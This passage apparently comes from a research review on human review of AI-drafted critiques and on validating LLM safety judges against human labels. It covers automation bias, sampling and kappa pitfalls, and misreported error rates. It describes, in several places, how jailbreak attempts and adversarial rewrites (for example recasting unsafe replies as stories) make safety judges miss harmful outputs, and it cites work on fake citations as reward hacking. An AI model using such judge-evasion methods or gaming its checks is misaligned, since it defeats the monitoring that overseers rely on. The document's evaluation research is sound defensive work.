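Drafts save less time than expected. In Saunders and colleagues' study, assisted labellers took slightly longer than unassisted ones because they listed more faults. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations by theme. On the main set of excerpts, people who saw a model's suggested tags took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people who didn't. Those who saw suggestions also answered a question about their quality, which may explain some of the difference.

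The most favourable result comes from translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators corrected error marks that GPT-4 had placed on machine translations. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because the drafts contained so many marks. The corrected versions had 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 when people worked alone. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

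Clinicians have had a similar experience with AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent.

So a draft seems to help people write more detail per hour without reducing the hours they work. This could still be worthwhile for training data. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes over a critique, and at that rate 10,000 critiques would take more than 8,000 hours. Drafts are less help to an operator who wants people to check everything. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems soon write more code than people can thoroughly review, and propose automated review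 as a practical monitor.

### Which faults reviewers notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and included several types of error. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't spot without understanding the written definitions. A safety critique that misapplies an exception in a policy contains this last type of error, so people who review critiques quickly may miss it.

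Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A developer of safety data may care more about the errors that got through. Participants with a low opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no real difference, but it was only 75 pence.

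People in that experiment always had a suggestion to check, but a reviewer has nothing to check when a critique leaves something out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains the usual distinction between errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. A reviewer can look up the claim that the adult maximum is two grams, but can notice that the critique never mentions the cold-and-flu drink only by working out what the critique should contain, which is most of the work of writing one.

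Medical records give some evidence for this. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' charts reported omissions more often than invented information.

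Zouhar and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they planted errors in translations and left them out of the draft marks. Translators with drafts marked 71% of these errors, while those working alone marked 56%, so the drafts evidently hadn't stopped people from reading the rest. However, the planted errors could be glaring, such as a mention of squirrels in a sentence about a meeting. Translators also added no marks to 88% of the passages that GPT-4 had left unmarked. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 missed little, though it could also mean that people looked less carefully at passages that seemed clean.

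### How far people move towards a draft

A draft can also change a reviewer's opinion, which is harder to detect than a missed error. Psychologists use "anchoring" for the influence of the first answer a person sees, and "automation bias" for the habit of trusting automated advice over contrary evidence. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much GPT-4's suggested tags influenced annotators. The tags chosen by a majority of five annotators had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's when the annotators saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. One tag, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 uses to 19. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported understanding the task better.

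These tags had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the labels improved. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had reference answers in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They hired online raters to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and looked closely at the 280 sentences on which their fact-checking model was least confident. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checking model's work.

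When the model was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better. They were correct 79% of the time when the model was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 62% for unaided raters.

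Whether a persuasive draft helps on average depends on how often it is right. If a share *a* of drafts are right, and seeing one adds *g* points of accuracy when it is right and costs *l* points when it is wrong, average accuracy rises only if

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*

The model was right on about 60% of the 280 hard sentences. At that rate, a 15-point gain in reviewers' accuracy where the model was right would only offset a loss of about 22 points where it was wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same gain would raise average accuracy even if reviewers accepted every one of its mistakes. Higher average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors.

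Looking things up doesn't necessarily help reviewers resist a model's wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and let them check its answers online. After checking, participants were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

### What expertise changes

Most of these reviewers were crowdworkers, but a developer of medical or legal judges would hire professionals, who seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that matched their own work, and other studies that did so found a much weaker bias. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who worked with a medical model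 mostly spotted its fabrications and made fewer errors overall.

But expertise protects only partially. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
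|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below that level. It is also uncertain how much expertise protects against wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a very strong effect of training level, but from only 20 trainee radiologists.

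### Unaided people err too

A fair argument for machine drafts is that people are often wrong without them. Jain and colleagues' raters were correct only 75.1% of the time on the full set of sentences, while the model alone was correct 87.7% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), the results changed greatly when eight annotators relabelled the material without seeing the automated judge's output. But those annotators hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.135), so their labels weren't clearly better. The researchers suggest that brief instructions may explain part of the disagreement.

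This reply is good when one person reviews each case, but weaker when several people vote, because different people's mistakes can cancel out while mistakes from a shared draft tend to remain in the final label. Suppose unaided annotators are wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. Suppose also that other annotators review drafts, 10% of which are wrong, and that they accept 70% of the wrong drafts and never reject a correct one. The table shows how often the final label is wrong.

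| | One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Same draft for everyone | 7% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

A draft makes a single reviewer far more reliable, but five reviewers working without a draft are more reliable than five who share one. Adding reviewers who share the same draft slightly reduces reliability, because each is more likely than not to accept its errors.

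Annotators aren't fully independent, because they find the same cases hard. If Jain and colleagues' raters had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Majority voting still helped, but it was right only 80.6% of the time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people's errors are more random when they annotate alone and more systematic when they start from a model's suggestions. A judge trained on these annotations can average out some of the random errors, but it will learn the systematic ones.

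### Whether corrections reach the judge

A good correction helps train a judge only if it changes what the judge learns. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know whether help from a critic leads to a better final model, but testing this directly was too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, and warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases.

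The assumption is least likely to hold for errors that reviewers usually miss. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 draft critiques contain the same misreading of a rule, and reviewers catch 31% of these errors, as in the emissions experiment. The training data would then contain 310 corrected examples and 690 with the error. Even though people had reviewed every critique, the judge would be trained on the wrong reading more than twice as often as the right one.

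The judge learns nothing from cases that filtering discards. It can learn more from corrected critiques, particularly if the developer keeps the original drafts. The developer can then use each pair for preference training, with the corrected critique as the chosen output and the draft as the rejected one. Both critiques address the same reply and differ only where an expert saw a fault, so this comparison is more precise than SAFETY-J's method of preferring every output from one version of the judge.

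The human work that most clearly improved CriticGPT was planting bugs, rather than editing critiques. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without these bugs, the critics did much worse on automated tests. A planted bug gave the people who rated critiques a known fault to look for, so their ratings were more consistent. A developer of safety judges could do the same by having a pharmacist insert a dangerous dose into a good reply and describe the mistake.

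### Ways to get more from reviewers

Asking reviewers for their own label before they see the draft is the most direct protection against anchoring. In the cold-and-flu case, a reviewer who has already written "unsafe, the drink contains paracetamol" will notice that the draft leaves this out. A reviewer who has written "safe" will see that the draft disagrees and have a reason to reread the exchange. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, showed annotators the model's output only after they had given their own answers, and the output included some examples they had overlooked. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. Asking for a label and a one-line reason would keep most of the benefit without making people write a whole critique.

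Changing what the draft contains takes less work. In Jain and colleagues' study, drafts that gave evidence without judgements raised raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from about 69% to 73%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then the full drafts, which included judgements, were making them perform worse, so a developer would need to repeat the test from time to time. Presenting arguments for both verdicts helped Recchia and colleagues' participants when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, and it neither helped nor harmed Jain and colleagues' raters.

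Planted errors help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, though they don't prevent those misses. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and have found 120 real ones, the real total is probably about 150, so 30 remain. If they catch only 31%, the total is probably nearly 390, and about 270 remain. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Reviewers would look much better if the planted errors were typos than if they were misread rules. Some planted errors should be omissions, which are easy to make by deleting the most important sentence from a good critique.

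Double review adds little if both people see the same draft. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, unanimous agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggested tags. A manager could easily have mistaken this for better quality. Showing the draft to only one reviewer and sending disagreements to an adjudicator would be more informative. This costs more, so a developer might do it only for doubtful cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) selects cases that several models label differently, hides those labels, and asks experts for a label and a reason. This method would miss errors that all the models share, but reviewing a random sample of the other cases would help to find them.

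Recording every edit takes almost no effort, and the record can supply pairs for preference training and help identify reviewers who accept everything. However, a reviewer who rarely edits may simply have received good drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two measures that would help tell the difference: requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Requiring a reason for every decision would also make accepting a draft nearly as much work as rejecting it, which matters because Beck and colleagues found that people corrected less when only corrections required extra work.

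None of these measures makes reviewed drafts suitable for testing the model that wrote them. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags, the average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

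## Checking a judge's verdicts against human labels

To validate a safety judge, researchers have people label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then count how often the labels and verdicts match. The score depends on the judge, but also on which outputs were sampled, who labelled them and how the researchers handled disagreement.

### Choosing the outputs

Unsafe outputs are usually rare, so a random sample contains too few of them. If 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about two. A tester could instead label 100 replies that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed, then weight each group's results by its share of all 10,000 replies.

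This works well for precision, because about 16 of the 100 flagged replies will be unsafe, but badly for sensitivity, because only five of the 9,410 replies the judge passed are unsafe. A sample of 100 passed replies has a 95% chance of containing none of those five, which would make the judge appear to miss nothing. If the sample contains one, it represents 94 replies, and the estimated sensitivity falls to about 50%. To measure misses, the tester needs extra outputs that are likely to be unsafe, such as replies that other judges flagged or users reported.

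An unbalanced sample can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested an automated check for invented references, which was right about 96% of the citations in the first sample. But 88% of those citations were real, so a program that called every citation real would have got only four fewer right. People then labelled 150 citations chosen to include many more fabrications. Weighted to reflect the whole collection, the check's accuracy was 72%, against 55% for the program that always answers "real". The second score is lower but gives much stronger evidence that the check works.

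### Labelling them and settling disputes

Labellers need written rules that have been tested before use. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers tried out their guide on 100 responses before auditing a judge. They compared the judge with each annotator separately as well as with the final agreed labels, so readers can see how far the result depends on one person. They also disclosed that they had added one rule after the first round of labelling, which matters because a late rule can unintentionally settle doubtful cases in the judge's favour.

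Blind labelling can lose some of its value if researchers later revisit only the labels that disagree with the judge's. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests a judge of computer code, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed. The final labels matched the judge's 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. Re-examining disagreements is a sensible way to find slips, but nobody rechecked the cases where person and judge agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained and the step could only raise agreement. The result would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had also rechecked a sample of the agreements or reported the level of agreement before re-examination.

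The simplest way to settle disagreements between annotators is a majority vote. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) did this for half of its pairs of replies, using three annotators who didn't know which model had written each reply. For the other half, which concerned child sexual abuse material, two specialists labelled each pair, and the more senior one decided the 3% on which they differed. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmful requests in finance, law and medicine, kept a request only if all three annotators agreed that it was harmful. This produces clean labels, but it removes the cases that people find hard, and a judge may do much worse on those.

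### Two human checks compared

TRIDENT contains 2,635 requests that break professional codes of ethics, such as a financial adviser's request for help hiding a conflict of interest. Hui and colleagues used it to test 19 models. Two other models, Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, acted as a jury and scored each reply from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. To check the jury, annotators scored replies from five models to 25 of the finance requests.

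In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how models respond. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a recent general model, to judge 9,250 replies. One person then labelled 185 of the replies.

| | TRIDENT | Surface-form study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Average of Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2 9B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
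| Replies checked | Five models' replies to 25 finance requests | 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture |
| Comparison | Average gap between human and jury scores | Kappa, with the annotator blind to the judge |
| Result | 0.0 to 0.3 points, depending on the model | 0.86 for unsafe compliance, 0.91 for refusal |

TRIDENT's result is weak evidence. Suppose a model clearly refuses 24 of the 25 requests, and both the jury and the annotators score those replies 1. The model fully complies with the last request, and the annotators score that reply 5 but the jury scores it 1. The average gap is 4/25, or 0.16, which would count as strong agreement even though the jury missed the only harmful reply. Hui and colleagues don't report a kappa or the number of harmful replies in the sample, so readers can't rule this out.

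The check also left out law and medicine, which supply about two thirds of the benchmark. Hui and colleagues rejected more candidate requests in those two fields because it was less clear whether the requests were harmful, so finance may have been the easiest of the three. The annotators who built the benchmark had a degree, had taken relevant courses and had passed an ethics quiz, but they didn't need a professional licence.

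The surface-form study gives much better evidence, and its kappa stayed above 0.8 in all three language groups. But it measures agreement with one annotator, and a second might have labelled the doubtful cases differently. The sample also contained a larger share of unsafe replies than the full set, which raises kappa. A judge that was right on 93% of both safe and unsafe replies would have a kappa of 0.86 if half the sample were unsafe, but 0.69 if 10% were, which is closer to the share in the full set.

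This also affects the study's other check, in which GPT-4o judged 250 of the replies. It agreed with Claude 95.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67. This sample contained far fewer unsafe replies than the one labelled by people, which could alone explain why kappa was lower than it was between Claude and the human labels.

Zhou and colleagues note that the two judges called almost the same number of the 250 replies unsafe, 21 and 19. They both flagged 14 of the same replies and disagreed on another 12. The choice of judge therefore hardly affects the overall rate of unsafe replies, but it often affects the verdict on a reply that at least one judge flagged.

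### Dividing by the wrong total

A validation study can collect good labels and still misstate the judge's errors. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Said and Sani sent harmful requests in English and Hausa to three leading models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the 1,440 replies. Two experts labelled 270 of these replies. The judge matched the human labels on 234 (86.7%), and its precision was 94.4%. Said and Sani also report a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, and conclude that the judge is rarely too strict.

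Those last two figures can't be right. The judge missed 26 unsafe replies, which is 9.6% of all 270 replies. The other ten mismatches must be false positives, which is 3.7% of 270. Said and Sani evidently divided both numbers by the total number of replies, instead of dividing the misses by the number of unsafe replies and the false positives by the number of safe ones.

They don't publish the four counts, but the other figures nearly determine them. If ten flags were wrong and precision was 94.4%, about 169 flags were right, which leaves 65 safe replies that the judge correctly passed.

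| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| **Judge: safe** | 26 | 65 | 91 |
| **Total** | 195 | 75 | 270 |

The judge therefore flagged 10 of the 75 safe replies, a false-positive rate of 13.3%, and missed 26 of the 195 unsafe ones, a false-negative rate of 13.3% as well. Because of rounding, the number of correct flags could be between 167 and 170, but both rates stay between 13.0% and 13.5%.

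The mistake was easy to overlook because most of the replies were unsafe, so even a high false-positive rate produced only ten false positives. The mistake would matter a great deal to anyone using the judge as a guardrail. Among 10,000 replies of which 1% are unsafe, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce 367 false positives, while a rate of 13.3% would produce 1,320. With the matching sensitivities, precision would be 20% and 6% respectively.

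Said and Sani may also have mislabelled a kappa. They report 0.692 as the agreement between their two experts, but if the judge made 167 correct flags, its own kappa against the human labels is also 0.692. This could be a coincidence. If they did mislabel it, the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed. Publishing the four counts would have settled both questions.

Counts matter even more when a judge uses several categories. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On one set of 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference judge 78% of the time but never chose "compliance". The reference judge gave that label to 128 replies, and Llama called most of them evasions. The 78% looks good only because the reference judge labelled 72% of the replies as refusals, so calling every reply a refusal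 would have scored nearly as well.

The reference judge here was another model, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error, but human labels suggest that the problem was real. Annotators labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers. After weighting, they found compliance in 28% of replies, while the reference judge found it in 15% on the same sample. Pairs of annotators agreed reasonably well, with kappas of 0.80 on one set and 0.70 on another. Printing the number of replies in each category, as Bin Safi recommends, would expose this kind of failure with no extra work.

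### Accuracy close to chance

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and tried in various ways to get four open models to comply. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 itself, and contractors who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. The team reviewed 90 of the contractors' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

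The team then tested four specialised judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. One judge scored 45% on one model's replies to plain requests and 58% on another's. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on how the team had obtained the replies.

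The way Schwinn and colleagues chose the outputs partly explains these alarming numbers. Most attempts ended in an obvious refusal, so to save effort they labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless output in the test was therefore one that StrongREJECT had misclassified. If a judge is right about 99% of 9,000 obvious refusals and 55% of 1,000 flagged outputs, its accuracy on all 10,000 is 94.6%. Developers could honestly report that figure even if Schwinn and colleagues were also right to say that the judge was close to guessing on the cases that matter.

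The text describing the labels gives the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages are swapped. StrongREJECT flagged all of these outputs and people judged only 22% of them harmful, so its precision on this material was about one in five.

Schwinn and colleagues show how a judge's false positives inflate the reported success of attempts to make a model misbehave. They multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision to remove these false positives. Several success rates fell sharply after this correction, and in one comparison the technique that had looked most effective became the least effective. A false positive becomes more likely when researchers make many attempts and count a success if the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a hundred harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag.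 The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request before concluding that the model has complied.

This correction can only lower a rate, because it leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed. Said and Sani's judge flagged 64.8% of all replies as unsafe, and multiplying by its precision of 94.4% gives 61.2%. But the judge missed more unsafe replies than it wrongly flagged, so the true rate was probably above 64.8%. Schwinn and colleagues couldn't correct for missed outputs, because nobody had labelled the ones that StrongREJECT passed. Unexamined material can contain many errors. In the citation study, the judge wasn't given references that an earlier check had accepted, and when people labelled 20 of those, they found that the earlier check was wrong about eight.

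Agreement among judges doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. For several kinds of request, Schwinn and colleagues found that the four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. They also measured a judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three had got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on these outputs, and another's from 54% to 17%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, accuracy would have stayed about the same. A majority vote among judges with the same weaknesses mostly repeats their mistakes.

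Some of the disagreement between people and judges may come from different standards. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work. In the surface-form study, a reply was unsafe only if it was useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Confident but useless instructions are harmful by the first rule and safe by the second, so a judge that follows one study's rule could be marked wrong in the other.

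The judges were also old for 2026. One was built on Llama 2, and none was a current general model like the one in the surface-form study. The result is good evidence that a judge that scores well on its developer's own test can do far worse on difficult material, but it is much weaker evidence about how today's best judges would do.

### Tone, style and wording

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Most safe refusals begin with an apology, so a judge that rewards apologies will often pick the right answer. To detect this, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models on 2,303 pairs of replies, asking which reply in each pair was safer or whether they were equal. They also paired replies with copies that differed only in an added opening apology and refusal, so the right answer for these pairs was always a tie.

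GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. GPT-4o's net preference was 83%, while Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49%. This comparison exaggerates the practical effect, since even a slight preference can decide between two nearly identical texts. When the researchers compared replies from different models, adding the apology to one reply changed its share of wins by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

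The judges' agreement with human labels ranged from 62% to 71% and gave little indication of how strongly they favoured apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but a net preference of 66% for apologies, while Command R Plus had one of the two lowest agreement scores but almost no preference for them. Combining three judges with opposite leanings reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested judges that give safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which is closer to how guardrails work. They took 100 replies, half of them unsafe, that three annotators had labelled. Another model rewrote the replies as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

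Some judges reacted quite differently, especially to stories:

| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original | Unsafe replies missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The largest change was 12 more misses and WildGuard's was five, out of only 50 unsafe replies, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more, but it wrongly flagged three more safe replies. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues altered the replies to mislead the judges. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate on the originals, then judged all 50 unsafe replies safe.

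These judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem less sensitive to tone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer judges in *Style Over Substance*. Most barely changed their verdicts when only the tone changed, but a few, including Llama Guard 4, still had clear weaknesses.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a prompt with the same definition of harm and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. For GPT-4.1's replies, the difference was only 2.1 points.

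Most of this instability came from copyright requests, where the measured rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in the other six categories. The definition of harm required information that would enable harmful behaviour, a test that is hard to apply to a paraphrase of a song. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate. It does demonstrate that a validation score applies only to the model and prompt tested, so an operator who rewrites the prompt needs to test the judge again.

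### What a high score justifies

If people labelled representative outputs blind and the judge matched them well, its operator can reasonably use it to estimate how often similar outputs break the same policy. The raw count still needs correcting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Write f for the share of outputs that the judge flags, which is the denominator of the earlier formula for precision:

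f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for the true share of unsafe outputs gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Said and Sani reported a rate of 64.8%, so f is 0.648. Their judge's sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.867, which gives a corrected rate of 70%. They were right to call their figure a lower bound, despite the mistake in the error rates. Any such estimate needs a margin of error that accounts for both samples. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs, which may not be true if they come from another model or are written in a different style.

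A high kappa doesn't justify running the judge as a guardrail, where the false positive rate often has to stay below 1%. To be 95% confident that it does, a tester needs about 300 safe outputs with no false alarms. The surface-form study had only 185 labelled replies, many of them unsafe, so it couldn't have shown this even if the judge had made no mistakes. Small samples also leave sensitivity uncertain, since a judge that catches all 30 unsafe outputs in a test could still miss nearly one in ten overall.

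Agreement on average also does not make any single verdict safe to rely on. The remaining errors may cluster in one category, as in Bin Safi's experiment, or in one style of writing. Few developers look for such clusters. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies of medical judges, and 36 of them report no test for bias. Once people have labelled the outputs, breaking the errors down by category requires no further labelling, and rewriting a few dozen replies in another style takes very little work.

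Comparing verdicts with human labels also doesn't test the critiques, so SAFETY-J's developers scored those claim by claim. An operator who wants to act on individual verdicts, for example by blocking replies to patients, needs people to read the flagged cases and a sample of the passed ones for as long as the judge is in use.

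## False positives and the work they make for reviewers

Reviewers spend time on every flag they check, and when harmful outputs are rare, they spend most of it on safe ones. Operators can reduce false alarms in several ways, and the best one depends on why the judge and the reviewer disagreed.

### Three reasons for a false alarm

The table gives three ways a judge can flag a reply that people labelled safe, using the example of a chatbot that answers questions about paracetamol.

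| Source of the mismatch | Example | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misread the reply | The chatbot refuses to name a fatal dose and gives a crisis line. The judge flags it for discussing overdose | The judge |
| The judge's standard is stricter than the reviewer's | The chatbot gives the correct daily maximum without asking about liver disease. The judge flags the missing question, but a pharmacist would let it pass | The policy |
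| The label didn't cover a real fault | Annotators checked only the dose, which is right. The reply also tells the user to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets | The label |

A reviewer can tell these cases apart by checking whether the judge's stated reason is true of the reply and, if so, whether it describes a policy violation. For the refusal, the reason is false. For the missing question, it is true, but the pharmacist's policy doesn't require the question. For the blood-pressure advice, the reason is true and describes a real violation. As with any draft critique, it helps if reviewers record their own verdict before reading it.

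Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, give a clear case of misreading. They built a defence for models that listen to speech, and used a judge based on a small Mistral model to count how often harmful requests succeeded. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 replies from five speech models without seeing its verdicts. They called 314 replies safe and 186 unsafe. The judge flagged 43 of the safe replies, a false-positive rate of 13.7%, and missed three of the unsafe ones, or 1.6%. (The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3/500, which is the same mistake of dividing by the total that Said and Sani made.)

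In all 43 false positives, the model clearly refused, then added something harmless, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could legally do instead. The judge seems to have flagged these responses because of their topic, without taking the refusal into account.

Lin and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "avoid". On 250 harmful spoken requests, the undefended Qwen2-Audio model refused 62.0% by this count and complied with 51.6% according to the judge. The two shares total 113.6%, so at least 34 replies were counted as both refusing and complying. Some were probably refusals that the judge misread, while others may have been harmful answers that contained a listed phrase.

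Misreadings that share a pattern are comparatively easy to deal with. A reviewer can dismiss most of them after a sentence or two, and a developer can add refusals followed by safe advice to the training data. Until then, they still distort results. The judge flagged 226 of the 500 replies, about a fifth more than the annotators called unsafe. Lin and colleagues infer that their defence works better than they reported. This is plausible because a defence that produces more refusals gives the judge more to misread, but they don't publish the errors separately for defended and undefended models.

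Faults that the labels didn't cover, by contrast, make a judge look worse than it is. The Eval-Pair Matrix is an extreme case, since none of its 25 apparent false alarms was a real one. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, give a more detailed example from MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. They assembled 2,482 test replies that were meant to be mostly acceptable. People read 30 flags for replies that were cut off or malformed, and all 30 were correct. Counting every flag as a false positive, as would have been natural with such a set, would have made these 30 look like mistakes.

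### Two judges and three physicians

A difference in standards is harder to spot than a misreading, because the judge's reason can be accurate and still not justify a flag. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports that such a difference nearly doubled the main result of a medical study.

The study tested whether a prompt could stop chatbots from giving firm medical answers without enough information. The prompt told a model to list what evidence it had and what it lacked, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it didn't. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with a standard one. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the primary judge. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the same replies with the same rubric.

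The new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% of replies to 24.7% when scored by the primary judge, a drop of 24.7 percentage points. The drop was 13.1 points when scored by Sonnet. Both judges scored 3,534 replies, including some from an extra test with contradictory evidence. They agreed on 67% of these replies, with a kappa of 0.19. The primary judge marked 1,147 replies unsafe that Sonnet marked safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

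The disagreements split 1,147 to 15, which suggests that the two judges used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, since random mistakes by both would have been spread more evenly. The paper defines overconfidence in two ways. In the introduction, a firm answer on thin evidence is unsafe only if it neither states its uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. In the methods, it is unsafe if it leaves out either one. A reply that admits doubt but doesn't ask for the missing information would be safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second.

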